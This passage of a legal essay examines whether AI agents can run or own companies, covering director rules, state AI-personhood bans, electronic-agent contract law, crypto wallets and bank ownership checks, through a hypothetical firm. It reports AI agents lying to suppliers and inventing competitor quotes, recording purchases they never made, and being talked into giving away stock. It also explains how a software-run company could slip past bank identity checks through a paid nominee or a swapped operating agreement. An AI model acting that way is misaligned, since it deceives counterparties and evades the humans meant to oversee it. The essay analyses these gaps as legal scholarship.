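| Chinese LLC | One director and one supervisor | No |
| German GmbH | One director | No |
| Japanese LLC | One representative | No |
| Indian LLP | Two designated partners | No |
| Swiss LLC | One managing director | Yes |

A company's human director may be a nominee, who lends their name to the company and follows someone else's instructions. LoPucki cites a newspaper investigation that found two people each listed as a director of more than 4,000 companies. Under a typical nominee contract, an "authorized person" gives the instructions and the client can end the appointment at any time. Directors have a legal duty to act in the company's interests, but LoPucki argues that owners often dominate them. An AI agent that controlled the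 shareholder could dominate the directors in the same way.

The rules still have some value because they give courts and investigators a person to question. LoPucki considers this their main function in every jurisdiction in the table that requires a human, except Switzerland and China, where the human is also supposed to exercise real oversight.

### Choosing the law that applies

A founder who dislikes these rules can form the company somewhere else, and under the internal affairs doctrine that place's company law will still apply when the company operates elsewhere. The usual justification for the doctrine is that a company would otherwise face conflicting demands. If one state required the members to elect a manager and another let the operating agreement appoint one, a company active in both states could not easily follow both rules.

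Courts usually describe internal affairs as the relations among a company and its owners, directors and officers. LoPucki considers this misleading because the law of the place of formation also determines who may form a company, what they must disclose and how much humans must take part in running it. These rules also affect outsiders, such as a New Yorker who stores files with Harbor Storage but has no say in whether Delaware or Wyoming requires a human manager.

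Governments charge fees for forming and maintaining companies, and in 2005 these fees brought in more than a quarter of Delaware's revenue. A government that adds rules may lose customers to one that doesn't, so LoPucki expects competition between governments to end in no meaningful regulation. Companies run by AI would stay available as long as some government was willing to sell them. Delaware, the most successful seller, is now considering a law to let AI agents manage companies, according to *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test* (Quinn, 2026).

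An existing company can also move to another jurisdiction by selling its assets to a new company there, merging into one, or converting into a company of that jurisdiction while remaining the same legal person. It doesn't have to move any servers or employees. Six of the eight jurisdictions in LoPucki's survey allowed companies to move both in and out by at least one of these methods. The other two, China and Japan, allowed none. If Harbor Storage's home state banned AI control, the AI agent might be able to merge the company into a new one in another state before the ban took effect.

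LoPucki gives an example in which ten jurisdictions each have a 90% chance of adopting a ban. If an AI-run company copied itself into all ten, one copy would survive on average. But if the ten decisions were independent, there would still be about a 35% chance (0.9 to the tenth power) that every jurisdiction adopted the ban. Legislators also copy each other, which makes that outcome more likely. *Can AI be conscious in Ohio*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports that many of the state bills against AI personhood share nearly identical text.

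The argument is strongest against a state acting alone. Congress could set one rule for every American company, although LoPucki thought in 2018 that serious reform was unlikely. Competition also does not stop a state from regulating business within its borders.

### What a state can refuse

Suppose Harbor Storage and its sister company are Delaware LLCs, and New York does not want to deal with companies that have no human owner. New York cannot dissolve them, because only the state of formation can do that. New York has two other powers, which LoPucki acknowledges.

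New York can set conditions for doing business there, or refuse permission altogether, as long as it does not interfere with interstate commerce. This limit matters for Harbor Storage, which sells online to customers in many states. New York could more easily defend in court a rule requiring every storage company with a local data centre to name a responsible human than one barring New Yorkers from buying storage in Delaware.

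A state can also seize property within its borders. If Harbor Storage had servers or a bank account in New York, a court there could use them to enforce an order. The company could keep its assets elsewhere, but it would have to give up some business to do so.

States have rarely used these powers to challenge how outside companies organise themselves. They generally ask a company from elsewhere to register, appoint a local agent and pay a fee. California goes further and applies parts of its corporation law to outside corporations that operate mainly in California, and several European countries traditionally required a company to incorporate where it had its headquarters. LoPucki thinks such rules would hardly affect an AI-run company, because they mostly concern shareholders' meetings and the election of directors. That is a fair criticism of the existing rules, but states could write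 new ones aimed directly at AI control, and are held back more by a lack of political will than by a lack of legal power.

### State bans on AI personhood

Legislators have been more willing to pass laws on AI personhood. *Can AI be conscious in Ohio* counts bills in twelve states since 2022 that would deny AI systems personhood, consciousness or both, and lists four that passed, in Idaho, North Dakota, Utah and Tennessee. North Dakota is a doubtful inclusion because its legislators dropped the ban before passing the bill. The Nonhuman Rights Project, an animal rights group, has challenged Utah's law in court, and the case was still pending in June 2026, according to The Regulatory Review.

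More such laws may follow. James (2026), in *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'*, reported in September that Kentucky Representative Adrielle Camuel was introducing a bill to prevent AI from being considered a person or used as a shield from criminal liability.

Idaho's statute, reproduced in *Idaho Legislation*, provides that artificial intelligence "shall not be granted personhood in the state of Idaho". The ban also covers environmental elements because the earliest bills of this kind were mainly a reaction to the "rights of nature" movement, which seeks legal personhood for rivers and other natural objects.

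If Harbor Storage were an ordinary Idaho LLC, a court could apply the ban to it by treating the company as the AI agent in another form. The better reading, though, is still that the company is the person and the agent is something it owns or uses.

The next sentence of the statute supports this reading. It preserves the legal personhood of any corporation or other business entity that Idaho law recognised before July 1, 2022. This could protect every kind of company recognised by then, or only the individual companies that already existed. If it protects kinds of company, a new LLC is protected because Idaho already recognised LLCs. If it protects only individual companies, Harbor Storage would not be protected if the founder formed it in 2026, but the ban still would not cover it, because it would be a company and not an artificial intelligence. A new kind of company designed for AI would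 have a weaker claim to protection, since Idaho did not recognise that kind of company in 2022.

Utah's law, like Tennessee's, probably does not affect ordinary companies. SAN's *States rush to deny AI personhood* describes the Idaho and Utah laws as preventing government bodies from recognising AI as a legal person, but an official can register an LLC without recognising its software as one.

Ohio's pending bill, by contrast, would bar AI systems from leadership positions in businesses. If Harbor Storage were an Ohio LLC, its owner would need to put a human in charge or argue that software does not hold a "position" when the operating agreement adopts its decisions. If it were a Delaware LLC that sold storage in Ohio, Delaware law would ordinarily govern who manages it. Ohio could close that gap by requiring companies that do business in the state to have human managers. In November, however,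 Trau (2026) reported in *Ohio likely won’t pass AI regulations before year ends* that legislators were unlikely to pass any AI regulation before their December deadline.

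## Signing contracts and holding assets

Harbor Storage can do business only if its contracts are enforceable. Its AI agent might agree to buy disk drives without any human reading the terms. American law has had rules for contracts made this way since about 2000, when legislators were mostly thinking of online shops and automatic ordering systems.

### Contracts that no human read

Every state except New York has adopted the *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (1999), another of the Uniform Law Commission's model laws. The act uses the term "electronic agent" for a program that starts or answers a transaction without a human reviewing each step, but such a program is not an agent in the legal sense.

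Under *Automated Transactions*, Minnesota's version of the central rule, two programs can form a contract between their users "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed" what the programs did or the terms they reached. A program and a human can also form one, for example when a customer clicks a button knowing that the click will complete an order. Neither Harbor Storage nor the supplier can therefore escape a purchase just because nobody on its side knew about it.

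Contract law normally requires an intention to make a deal. According to the drafters' commentary, that intention comes from the programming and use of the machine, so no human needs to have it at the moment of the deal. The drafters also considered that artificial intelligence might one day let programs act autonomously rather than just automatically, and left courts free to extend the definition to such programs.

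The supplier still has to connect the order to Harbor Storage. Under the uniform act, an electronic signature counts as a person's if it was that person's act, and under its commentary, this includes acts done through an electronic agent. The supplier can use any evidence to prove the connection, such as that the order came from the company's email account, carried its usual digital signature, and looked like earlier orders the company had paid for.

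Congress passed a federal counterpart, the E-SIGN Act, in 2000. It covers transactions in interstate or foreign commerce, including those in New York. Under its section on electronic agents, in the U.S. Code's *Electronic Signatures in Global and National Commerce* (2004), a court cannot reject a contract solely because software made it, if the software's action is legally attributable to the party to be bound. The act does not define when an action is attributable, so that depends on state law.

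The federal definition of an electronic agent, reproduced by OpenJurist, covers programs that act "in whole or in part without review or action by an individual". An AI agent easily meets this definition. But an electronic signature has to come from a "person" who intends to sign. At Harbor Storage that person is the company, which signs through the AI agent. If the company has no members, the last human intention behind its signature is the founder's decision to put the agent in charge, perhaps years earlier. The drafters' commentary suggests that this decision is enough, but the drafters were probably not thinking of a company with no humans in it.

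These statutes remove only the objection that no human took part in the contract. Ordinary contract law still governs what the terms mean and whether fraud or a mistake undoes the deal. The uniform act also protects humans who deal with software. A customer who types 100 instead of 10 can cancel if the program gave no chance to correct the error, as long as the customer reports it promptly and has not benefited from the order.

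### When the software makes a mistake

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a passenger had asked the airline's chatbot about reduced fares for people travelling after a death in the family. The chatbot replied that Moffatt could buy a ticket and apply for the reduction within 90 days. The reply linked to a page with the airline's actual policy, which did not allow claims after the trip. British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal ordered Air Canada to pay about C$650 in damages, plus interest and fees. It reasoned that the airline was responsible for everything on its website, whether it came from a fixed page or a chatbot.

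Moffatt won on negligent misrepresentation (carelessly giving false information that someone reasonably relies on), not breach of contract. The tribunal handles small claims, and its decisions do not bind other courts. The case is still a useful test of attribution, because the company had to pay even though the chatbot's answer contradicted company policy.

*Quoine v B2C2* (2020) concerned trades that programs made with each other at a price far above the market rate. Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange in Singapore, where B2C2 traded using software that set its prices automatically. In April 2017 a fault at Quoine cut off outside price data. B2C2's program then used a price that its programmer had chosen for times when market data ran out, 10 bitcoin for one ether, which was about 250 times the market rate. Quoine's system closed out other customers' positions at roughly that price. Quoine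 reversed the trades the next day, although its terms made completed trades irreversible, and B2C2 sued.

Singapore's Court of Appeal upheld B2C2's contract claim by four judges to one. Under Singapore law, a court can set aside a contract if one side made a fundamental mistake and the other side knew. The majority considered what B2C2's programmer knew from when he wrote the program until the trades took place. He had not foreseen the fault or chosen the price to exploit such a fault, so the court did not set the trades aside. Lord Mance, dissenting, would have asked whether a reasonable trader who saw the prices would have recognised a mistake at once.

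The majority's test works for a program like B2C2's, which always gives the same output for the same input, but the trial judge left open how the law should treat software that could be said to have a mind of its own. Suppose a supplier accidentally lists a $300 drive at $30, and Harbor Storage's AI agent records in its log that the price is a typing error and orders a thousand. The people who trained the model know nothing about the order, and the founder may have left the company. If only a programmer's knowledge counts, Harbor Storage keeps the drives for $30 each.

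This result seems wrong, and an American court could avoid it fairly easily. In the United States, a party can often cancel a contract over its own basic mistake if the other side had reason to know of the mistake. That test is closer to Lord Mance's and doesn't depend on finding a human who knew about it. The agent's log would be strong evidence.

AI agents may also deceive the other side. Sources' *What happens when AI runs a store* describes a simulated vending-machine business in which versions of Claude lied to suppliers and made up quotes from competitors. If Harbor Storage's agent did this to get a discount, the supplier could probably cancel the contract. American law lets a party cancel if it relied on an important false statement, even if whoever made the statement believed it, so the supplier would not have to prove that the agent knew the statement was false.

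### One contract in four versions

Suppose the AI agent orders $300,000 worth of disk drives in Harbor Storage's name. The supplier delivers them, but Harbor Storage doesn't pay. In each version of the company, the supplier's claim is against the company, not the AI agent.

| Version | Whom does the contract bind? | Who decides whether Harbor Storage sues or settles? | What can the supplier seize after winning in court? |
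|---|---|---|---|
| Active human owner | The company | The owner | The company's bank balance, equipment and unpaid customer bills |
| Passive human owner | The company | The AI agent, unless the owner steps in | The same |
| No owner | The company, if it still exists | The AI agent | The same |
| Foreign entity | The company, if the law of its home country recognises it | Unknown to outsiders | Whatever lies within reach of a court that will enforce the judgment |

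Approving the order does not make an active owner personally liable for it. Suppliers therefore often ask the owner of a small company for a personal guarantee, a separate promise to pay if the company doesn't. A company with no owner has nobody to give one, so a careful supplier would ask for payment in advance. That limits how much Harbor Storage can buy on credit, whatever the law allows.

When the owner is passive, the difficult case is an order by the software that breaks the company's own rules. The operating agreement might cap each purchase at $100,000, and the owner might cite the cap to dispute a larger bill. If a human employee had placed the order, the supplier could rely on apparent authority, the rule that protects outsiders who reasonably trust the powers a company seems to have given someone. A court would probably protect the supplier in this case too, since the company gave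 the software the means to sign and kept the cap private. If the supplier knew about the cap, its case would be much weaker.

If Harbor Storage has no owner, an order it places in its first 90 days without members binds it in the ordinary way. If it orders later, a court might decide that the company had already dissolved, and buying drives to expand is hardly part of winding up. A supplier who didn't know about the dissolution would still have a good argument that the contract holds. Even if the contract fails, the supplier could claim the drives back or ask for their value, because a court is unlikely to let the company keep them for nothing.

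The main problem with the foreign entity is collecting what it owes. A supplier in Ohio could sue there and seize any bank account or servers the entity has in the United States. If the assets are abroad, the supplier needs a foreign court to enforce the American judgment, and it may not know which country to try. The supplier could protect itself by naming a court and a governing law in the contract, and by asking for a deposit.

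If Harbor Storage pays and the supplier never delivers, Harbor Storage can sue in its own name in every version, as long as the law recognises the company. American courts generally require a company to appear through a lawyer, so the AI agent cannot argue the case itself. The lawyer will want to know who has authority to give instructions. An owner can easily confirm this, but without an owner the lawyer has to rely on an operating agreement that names a program.

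### Owning money and controlling it

If a supplier wins in court against Harbor Storage, the court can order the bank to pay the supplier from the company's account without the company's cooperation. The bank can also freeze the account or lock the AI agent out, even if the agent knows the password and is the only one who uses the account.

Cryptocurrency works differently. A blockchain records coins against addresses, each with a matching private key (a long secret number). The network accepts any transfer signed with that key, without checking who used the key or who owns the coins. A wallet is the software or device that stores keys and signs transfers. In a self-custodial wallet, no bank or exchange keeps a copy of the key.

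An AI agent that has the private key can control funds it does not own. If Harbor Storage buys the coins with its own money, they belong to Harbor Storage, just as the cash in a shop's safe belongs to the shop even if a cashier knows the combination. However, a locksmith can open a safe, while nobody can realistically guess a private key.

Control can also affect ownership. In 2022 the bodies behind the Uniform Commercial Code, the model for most American commercial law, added rules for digital assets such as bitcoin. Under these rules, a buyer who pays for such an asset in good faith, takes control of it and has no notice of anyone else's claim can keep it, even if the seller had no right to sell. If the AI agent spent Harbor Storage's coins against the owner's wishes, the owner might be unable to recover them from someone who innocently accepted them as payment.

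Suppose Harbor Storage keeps all of its $2 million in a wallet whose key only the AI agent can use, and the drive supplier wins its case. If the company has an owner, active or passive, the court can order the owner to get the money released and can fine or jail an owner who refuses. If the company has no owner, the court can make the same order against the company, but there may be nobody to jail. The supplier would have a valid claim on the coins but no direct way to collect them. It could wait until the agent moved coins through an exchange that obeys court orders, or ask the court to seize the servers.

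Seizing the servers might work because a key is data and has to be stored somewhere. Whoever runs the computer can usually copy the key, although some hardware makes this difficult. When an AI is said to hold the key, a human who operates the AI often could get it and has chosen not to. Harbor Storage's agent has exclusive control only if no owner, host or developer can get the key.

Companies already sell wallets for AI agents. White, in *Coinbase must be concerned I'm at risk of running out of material*, quotes a news report that a tool from the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase lets AI bots "independently hold funds" and send payments. White responded with a mock instruction telling such a bot that the best investment was to send everything to White. The risk is real, because anyone who can persuade the agent can also spend the money. Similarly, Wall Street Journal reporters talked an AI-run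 vending machine into giving away its stock, according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026).

A purchasing agent called Vendo was harder to fool. *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes a test in which Fortune journalists gave Vendo a forged letter on hotel paper. Vendo rejected the letter, and it also refused a request to shut itself down and hand control to a human. But when flooded with simultaneous requests, it recorded purchases it had not made. A company that relied on such records could be wrong about what it owned.

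### Andon Market

The best-known attempt to let an AI agent run a shop is Andon Market, a San Francisco boutique that opened in April 2026 with Luna, an agent built on Claude, as its manager. The shop's website called it the city's first "AI-owned" retail store and included a statement from Luna, "I own this store." Some news outlets repeated the claim, including Lake Geneva News, which described the shop as "owned and operated" by an AI bot.

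Andon Labs, a start-up that tests how AI models behave when they run businesses, appears to own the store. Co-founder Axel Backlund told ABC News that he and the other founder, Lukas Petersson, signed the lease, according to Good Morning America. Petersson gave NBC News a similar account, quoted in Slashdot's *AI That Bankrupted a Vending Machine is Now Running a Store*, and added that Luna sometimes struggled with permits and other legal matters. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that Andon Labs also supplied $100,000 and a company card, and that it formally employs the staff.

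None of these accounts mentions a separate company for the shop, let alone one without a human owner. Luna is therefore probably, in law, a tool of Andon Labs, and the candles probably belong to Andon Labs or a company it controls. The shop most resembles Harbor Storage with an active human owner.

Luna's control over everyday contracts is more substantial. Andon Labs reportedly gave it authority over stock, prices, opening hours and supplier contracts. *On Running a Real Business*, an Andon Market post in Luna's name, lists access to a bank account and purchasing tools. It describes Luna ordering tinned seafood and greeting cards, and agreeing to sell artists' work on commission, without prior human approval. Under the electronic-agent rules, such orders can bind the company that deployed Luna.

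The post is weak evidence of Luna's independence because it is promotional text written in Luna's name. It also mentions a "Board" that Luna consults about broken tools and strategic questions. A reporter for the news site SFGate, quoted by Slashdot, found in September that humans still had to "rubber stamp" Luna's decisions. The arrangement may have changed between April and September, or the humans may have checked only some decisions.

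Stan's account of a dismissal in August gives the most detail about who made each decision. A worker had arrived late for 17 of 23 shifts. Luna had written an attendance policy months earlier but lost track of it. Andon Labs told Luna to search its memory for the policy and assess whether the worker was still a good fit. Luna recommended dismissal, and humans at the company reviewed the recommendation and carried it out. This seems inconsistent with Petersson's claim, reported by Lichtenberg, that the company's shops and cafés have no human decision-makers.

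Luna was told to make a profit, but by September the original $100,000 had fallen to $60,000, and revenue was well below the cost of running the AI model. One employee told IEEE Spectrum that it was "almost like I'm running the store". That month Andon Labs announced Pion, a platform that lets other people hand a business to AI agents with access to email, phones and banking. It began as a research preview with a waiting list.

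### Manfred and its LLC

In May 2026, ClawBank, a project that builds financial tools for AI agents, announced that its agent Manfred had formed a company without any direct instruction to do so, and cited a registration for Aineko LLC in Ohio, according to JBizNews. Manfred also reportedly had a tax number, an insured bank account and a cryptocurrency wallet. Justice Conder, ClawBank's founder, said that as far as the company knew, no AI agent had done this before. Gadget Review's *AI Agent Files Its Own Company Papers and Opened a Crypto Wallet* quotes a post in Manfred's name claiming that the agent does not need permission to exist and is "the precedent".

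Manfred may have filled in and submitted the form that created the LLC, but under Ohio law the organizer has to be a human or a company that used Manfred to do it. Ohio Revised Code's *Articles of organization* (2021) requires "one or more persons" to execute the articles that create an LLC, and the Ohio Revised Code (2021) defines the organizer as the person who executes them. The articles must also name a statutory agent, Ohio's term for a registered agent, and include that agent's signed acceptance.

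Conder or one of Conder's companies is an obvious candidate to have signed for Aineko. Claw Times, a minor online outlet, identifies Conder as the founder of Fraction Software LLC in Kent, Ohio, but this does not establish who signed. The tax number also suggests that a human took part, since an application for one normally has to name a responsible individual.

The registration would not establish who owns Aineko either, because Ohio requires the filing to include the company's name and statutory agent but not its members. JBizNews's report on ClawBank's announcement does not name any members.

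Aineko cannot "belong to" Manfred in the sense of ownership, because a member's interest in an LLC is property and Manfred cannot own property. If the phrase means that Manfred makes the company's decisions, it may be true, but then Aineko is run by an AI and owned by someone else. The remaining possibility is that Aineko has no members and so belongs to nobody. ClawBank's reported claims are about how Manfred formed the company, and do not include a founder who withdrew.

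In July, ClawBank and another company, Shodai, announced that two incorporated AI agents had negotiated and signed a contract. Unchained reports that the agents agreed on the scope, price and deadline for a logo and signed through an ordinary electronic signature service. They then linked the document to a smart contract that could carry out its terms. Conder said the demonstration was unscripted and the agents' only goal was to find another legal entity and buy or sell something.

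The electronic-agent statutes would allow such a contract if each party were a separate company. Conder's instruction also makes attribution easier, because a human set the programs to work for this purpose. The demonstration is weaker evidence that AI agents can deal with strangers, because ClawBank supplied the agents and a small order for a logo gave nobody much reason to go to court.

Other firms now sell the same service. In May 2026 the financial company Meow announced in a post by Arvanaghi (2026), *AI Agents Can Now Form Your Company*, that "each agent can run its own LLC", with its own account and card. The title says "your" company, and the post describes the AI agent walking "you", the human customer, through the steps. "Its own LLC" therefore most naturally means a company that the agent runs and the customer owns.

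## Identity checks by tax authorities, banks and ownership registers

Before a new American company can trade, it usually deals with a state filing office, a registered agent, the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) and a bank. Each asks for at least one name, but most do little to check the answer. When Harbor Storage is formed, its founder is its only member and can answer all their questions truthfully. Answering becomes difficult after the founder withdraws, when the company has to update a form or open an account at a new bank.

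| Step | Whom does the company name? | What does anyone verify? | What could Harbor Storage truthfully write with no owner? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formation filing | An organizer and a registered agent | That the form is complete | The founder or a formation company as organizer |
| Registered agent | A human contact, in some states | Usually nothing | A lawyer paid to receive its mail |
| Federal tax number | A human "responsible party" | That the name matches the person's tax number | Nobody |
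| First account at a bank | Any human who owns 25% or more, and one human in control | That each person named is who they claim to be | No owners, and nobody in control unless a human really runs the company |

### Formation and the registered agent

The filing that creates an LLC often does not name its members, as with Aineko in Ohio, and the organizer who signs it can be a lawyer or formation company with no further connection to the business. In a 2006 review of state practices, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, found that most states did not ask for owners' names at formation and that none verified the identities of company officials. If Harbor Storage's filing never named the founder as a member, it stays accurate after the founder leaves.

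One firm may act as registered agent for thousands of companies. Some states, such as Delaware, also require a human contact. Harbor Storage could pay a lawyer to fill this role and truthfully name that lawyer as its contact.

Formation agents, the firms that set up companies for a fee, could ask customers for more identification than the state does. The political scientists Michael Findley, Daniel Nielson and Jason Sharman tested whether they do in *Global Shell Games* (2012). Posing as consultants who wanted a company and preferred not to identify themselves, they sent about 7,400 emails to some 3,700 firms in 182 countries. They randomly varied the emails so that some came from supposed customers with an obvious risk of corruption or terrorist financing, and some offered to pay extra for confidentiality.

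Under international standards, such firms should identify their customers. In 48% of the replies, the firm did not ask for proper identification, and in 22% it did not ask for any identity documents. Firms in well-known tax havens followed the standards more often than firms in rich countries such as the United States and Britain.

The experiment measured only first replies, so some firms might have asked for documents before completing a sale. It is more than a decade old and did not test banks. But the researchers did everything by email, which an AI agent can also do, and a firm that sells a company without asking for a passport has no way to tell that its customer is software.

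### The federal tax number

The IRS identifies a business by its employer identification number, which banks commonly ask for even if the company has no employees. On the application, the company names a "responsible party", the person who ultimately owns or controls it. Since May 2019, the responsible party has had to be a human unless the applicant is a government body. According to the IRS instructions, the responsible party should have enough power over the company's money to direct what happens to it in practice. The AI agent at Harbor Storage fits this description except that it is not human.

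The online application requires the responsible party's own tax number, and the IRS checks that the name and number match. The IRS does not investigate whether that person controls the company, but whoever signs the application does so under penalty of perjury. A foreigner who has no American tax number and cannot get one can apply by fax or post, for example.

After the founder of Harbor Storage withdraws, the company has 60 days to report a new responsible party, but it has nobody to report. If the AI agent sends the $500,000 to a political group on day 30, the update is not yet due. The penalty for missing the deadline is also mild. The main warning on the form is that the company may miss tax notices while interest and penalties build up. Many companies seem not to update their records. In 2021 the IRS announced that it would write to about 100,000 holders of employer identification numbers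 whose responsible party appeared to be out of date.

The IRS's default tax rules don't cover an LLC without members either. By default, the IRS ignores an LLC with one member and taxes that member directly, and it treats an LLC with several members as a partnership. Before leaving, the founder could avoid the problem by choosing to have Harbor Storage taxed as a corporation.

Software can still fill in the form. ClawBank's agent reportedly obtained its number within seconds, but Rentier Digital's *An AI Just Got a Bank Account*, a celebratory blog post about the event, mentions that the agent's human developer signed as guarantor.

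### The bank's two tests

Banks make the most serious check. A rule that the Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN) issued in 2016 requires banks, securities brokers and some other financial firms to find out who is behind a company that opens an account. As FinCEN's *CDD Rule Consolidated FAQs* (2026) put it, they have to "obtain, verify, and record" the identities of the company's beneficial owners. The rule uses two tests:

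- Ownership. The company names every human who directly or indirectly owns 25% or more of it. There may be several such people or none.
- Control. The company names one human with significant responsibility to control, manage or direct it.

Many ordinary companies have nobody to list under the ownership test. If five people own 20% each, for example, none of them reaches the 25% threshold. The bank can still identify a person under the control test. FFIEC's *Assessing Compliance with BSA Regulatory Requirements*, a manual for bank examiners, describes this person as "a single individual", such as a chief executive or chief financial officer. In this rule an individual is a human being, so neither another company nor a program qualifies.

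A nonprofit corporation has no owners, so under the rule a bank applies only the control test to it. The drafters had therefore considered organisations without owners, and they still required a human in charge.

Harbor Storage can truthfully leave the ownership part of the form blank if it has no members, or if it and its sister company own each other. But it has to name someone under the control test, and the AI agent makes all the decisions. Unless it hires a human with real authority, it has no truthful answer, and a bank that follows the rule should turn it away.

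A bank must confirm that the person named as a company's owner or controller is who they claim to be, for example from a driving licence, but it does not have to prove that this person really owns or controls the company. The bank may rely on what the customer supplies unless it knows of facts that reasonably cast doubt on that information, according to the Federal Register's *Customer Due Diligence Requirements for Financial Institutions* (2016).

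Harbor Storage could easily give the bank such facts by accident. Banks often ask to see an LLC's operating agreement, and Harbor Storage's agreement lets software make every decision. A founder who wanted to avoid questions could show the bank an ordinary agreement, open the account, and adopt the software agreement afterwards.

A company with a passive human owner can reasonably name that person under both tests, because the owner holds 100% of the company and, as its only member, has the legal power to direct it. The bank's file is then accurate, although it doesn't show who will decide on the $500,000 payment.

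Rentier Digital reports that Brian Armstrong, the chief executive of Coinbase, said in March 2026 that AI agents cannot open bank accounts because they fail identity checks. A self-custodial wallet avoids those checks, but Harbor Storage would still need an account to pay suppliers who want dollars.

### Changes to the bank rule in 2026

On February 13, 2026, FinCEN relaxed the rule that a bank must repeat the check each time a company opens another account. Cleary Gottlieb's *FinCEN Issues Exceptive Relief to Streamline Beneficial Ownership Requirements* (2026) explains that a bank may now limit the check to when the company opens its first account there, when the bank learns of facts that cast doubt on the earlier answers, and when the bank's own procedures for monitoring risk call for it.

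The change saves ordinary businesses from giving the same answers repeatedly. It also helps Harbor Storage. Suppose the founder opens the company's first account while still a member and then withdraws. Under the old rule, the bank would have asked again when the company wanted a second account, and the AI agent would have had nobody to name. Now the agent can open the second account at the same bank using the founder's old answers, as long as the bank doesn't learn that the founder has left.

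On November 17, FinCEN proposed making the relief permanent. According to WilmerHale's *FinCEN Proposes Revisions to Beneficial Owner Information Collection* (2026), the proposal would also stop banks from accepting an individual taxpayer identification number in place of a Social Security number. The IRS issues these taxpayer numbers to people who cannot get a Social Security number. The proposal would also confirm that banks may ask about immigration status and permission to work where other risk factors justify it. The public can comment until January 19, 2027. These changes affect which humans a company can easily name, but they do not change the two tests.

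### The Corporate Transparency Act

Banks keep the identity information they collect in their own files. To create a central register as well, Congress passed the Corporate Transparency Act, which became law on January 1, 2021. The act required most small companies to give FinCEN each beneficial owner's name, date of birth, address and identity document number. The register was never public, but police and prosecutors could search it, and banks could search it with the customer's consent.

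The act defines a beneficial owner as an individual who directly or indirectly exercises "substantial control" over a company or owns or controls at least 25% of it. Under FinCEN's original regulations, substantial control covered senior officers, people who could appoint or remove those officers, and anyone else who directed important decisions. A company had to report everyone who qualified, whereas under the bank rule it has to name only one person in control.

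The act exempted 23 kinds of organisation from the start, including banks, companies above a set threshold of American staff and revenue, and tax-exempt groups such as 501(c)(4) organisations. Harbor Storage, a small private LLC, is the sort of company Congress meant to cover.

Companies formed in the United States no longer have to report their beneficial owners to FinCEN. The agency exempted them in an interim rule published on March 26, 2025, *Beneficial Ownership Information Reporting Requirement Revision and Deadline Extension* (2025). As Morrison Foerster's *FinCEN Ends Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements for U.S. Companies* explains, only companies formed under foreign law and registered to do business in a US state or tribal jurisdiction may still have to report. Even they do not report American owners. The final rule, FinCEN's *Beneficial Ownership Information Reporting Requirement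 Revision* (2026), took effect on August 14, 2026, and also removed the duty to identify any American who filed a company's registration papers.

FinCEN announced at the same time that it would delete the information about Americans that companies had already submitted. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent defended the rule as "eliminating a burdensome reporting requirement for millions of law-abiding business owners" (quoted in Singh, 2026, *Trump administration sued over rollback of corporate ownership reporting rules*).

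On October 27, the attorneys general of 20 states and the District of Columbia sued in federal court in Oregon to overturn both rules. They argue that an agency may not repeal a law by regulation, and that the exemption covers more than 99.9% of the companies that originally had to report. According to Sidley's *State Attorneys General Sue to Challenge FinCEN’s Beneficial Ownership Reporting Rule*, they also asked the court to halt the deletion, and it is unclear whether FinCEN has begun it. The exemption remains in force while the case continues. If the states win, American companies may have to report again.

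For now, the three versions of Harbor Storage formed in the United States report nothing to FinCEN, whether the owner is active, passive or absent. The foreign version reports only if it registers to do business in a state, which a company that sells online storage from servers abroad may never need to do.

If the foreign company does register, its ownership report may not show who is behind it. A foreign company whose owners are all Americans need not name them, and a company with no human owner or controller has nobody to list. An investigator who finds no owner in the report cannot tell which kind of company it is without asking the company or finding a bank that knows.

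### New York and the European Union

New York passed its own LLC Transparency Act in 2023, which was supposed to make LLCs formed or doing business in the state report their beneficial owners to its Department of State. A Delaware LLC registered to sell storage in New York would have had to file, which would have closed one of the gaps left by the internal affairs doctrine.

But New York's legislators had borrowed their definitions from the federal act, so when FinCEN narrowed the federal rule, it narrowed New York's law too. The legislature passed a bill in 2025 to give the state its own definitions, but Governor Kathy Hochul vetoed it that December. When the law took effect on January 1, 2026, it applied only to LLCs formed outside the United States and authorised to do business in New York. An American LLC with no members has nothing to file there, and the foreign version of Harbor Storage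 has to file only if it registers in the state.

A 2015 directive required European Union members to keep registers of beneficial owners. A later directive opened the registers to the public, but in 2022 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that unrestricted public access violated the owners' privacy, and several countries closed their registers to the public. Legislation from 2024 gives access to journalists, campaign groups and others with a legitimate interest, and governments had until July 2026 to put this into national law. An EU regulation with common rules on who counts as a beneficial owner will apply from July 2027.

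When nobody can find a human owner for a company, EU law requires the company to identify its senior managers instead. This works better in Europe than it would in the United States, because many European companies, such as the German GmbH, must have a human director they can name.

### A company with no human to register

Ownership registers exist to identify people who hide behind companies, and their designers assumed that every company has someone behind it. In its guidance on the original federal rule, FinCEN said that a company might have no 25% owner, but it expected every company to have at least one human in substantial control and so at least one person to report.

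An ownerless Harbor Storage would not fit this expectation even if the courts restored the federal register. The AI agent has substantial control in the everyday sense, but the act covers only individuals, and the founder has given up control. An investigator might argue that the founder still exercises it indirectly because the founder wrote the instructions that the software follows. That argument is plausible if the founder can still change those instructions, but much weaker otherwise, because the founder is then in roughly the position of someone who sold a business with a detailed manual.

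If no human meets the legal tests for control of a British company, the company can file a statement on the United Kingdom's public register that it has no "registrable person". This is more honest than inventing one, but the statement alone does not distinguish a company with many small shareholders from a company run by software, and the two call for different follow-up questions.

If Harbor Storage had a passive owner, its entry in the register would be correct, but a reader would reasonably assume that the owner makes the important decisions. Neither the bank rule nor the federal act requires anyone to report whether software makes a company's decisions.

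Arbel, Goldstein and Salib separate these two problems in *How to Count AIs* (2026). They use "thin" identification to mean tying an AI's actions to a human, and compare it with banks' checks on their customers. "Thick" identification means working out which AI agent acted, when agents can copy themselves, merge and disappear. A bank form can provide thin identification if the company has an owner, but it can't provide thick identification. A bank could therefore hold accounts for fifty companies under fifty different owners without knowing that the same AI agent ran all of them.

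### Paid nominees

A company with nobody to name in an identity check can pay a person to act as its nominee. Suppose the ownerless Harbor Storage hires someone online for $1,000 a month, gives them the title of manager, and has them sign whatever the AI agent sends. The bank's identity check will succeed because it examines the nominee, who has a real name, a real address and a valid driving licence.

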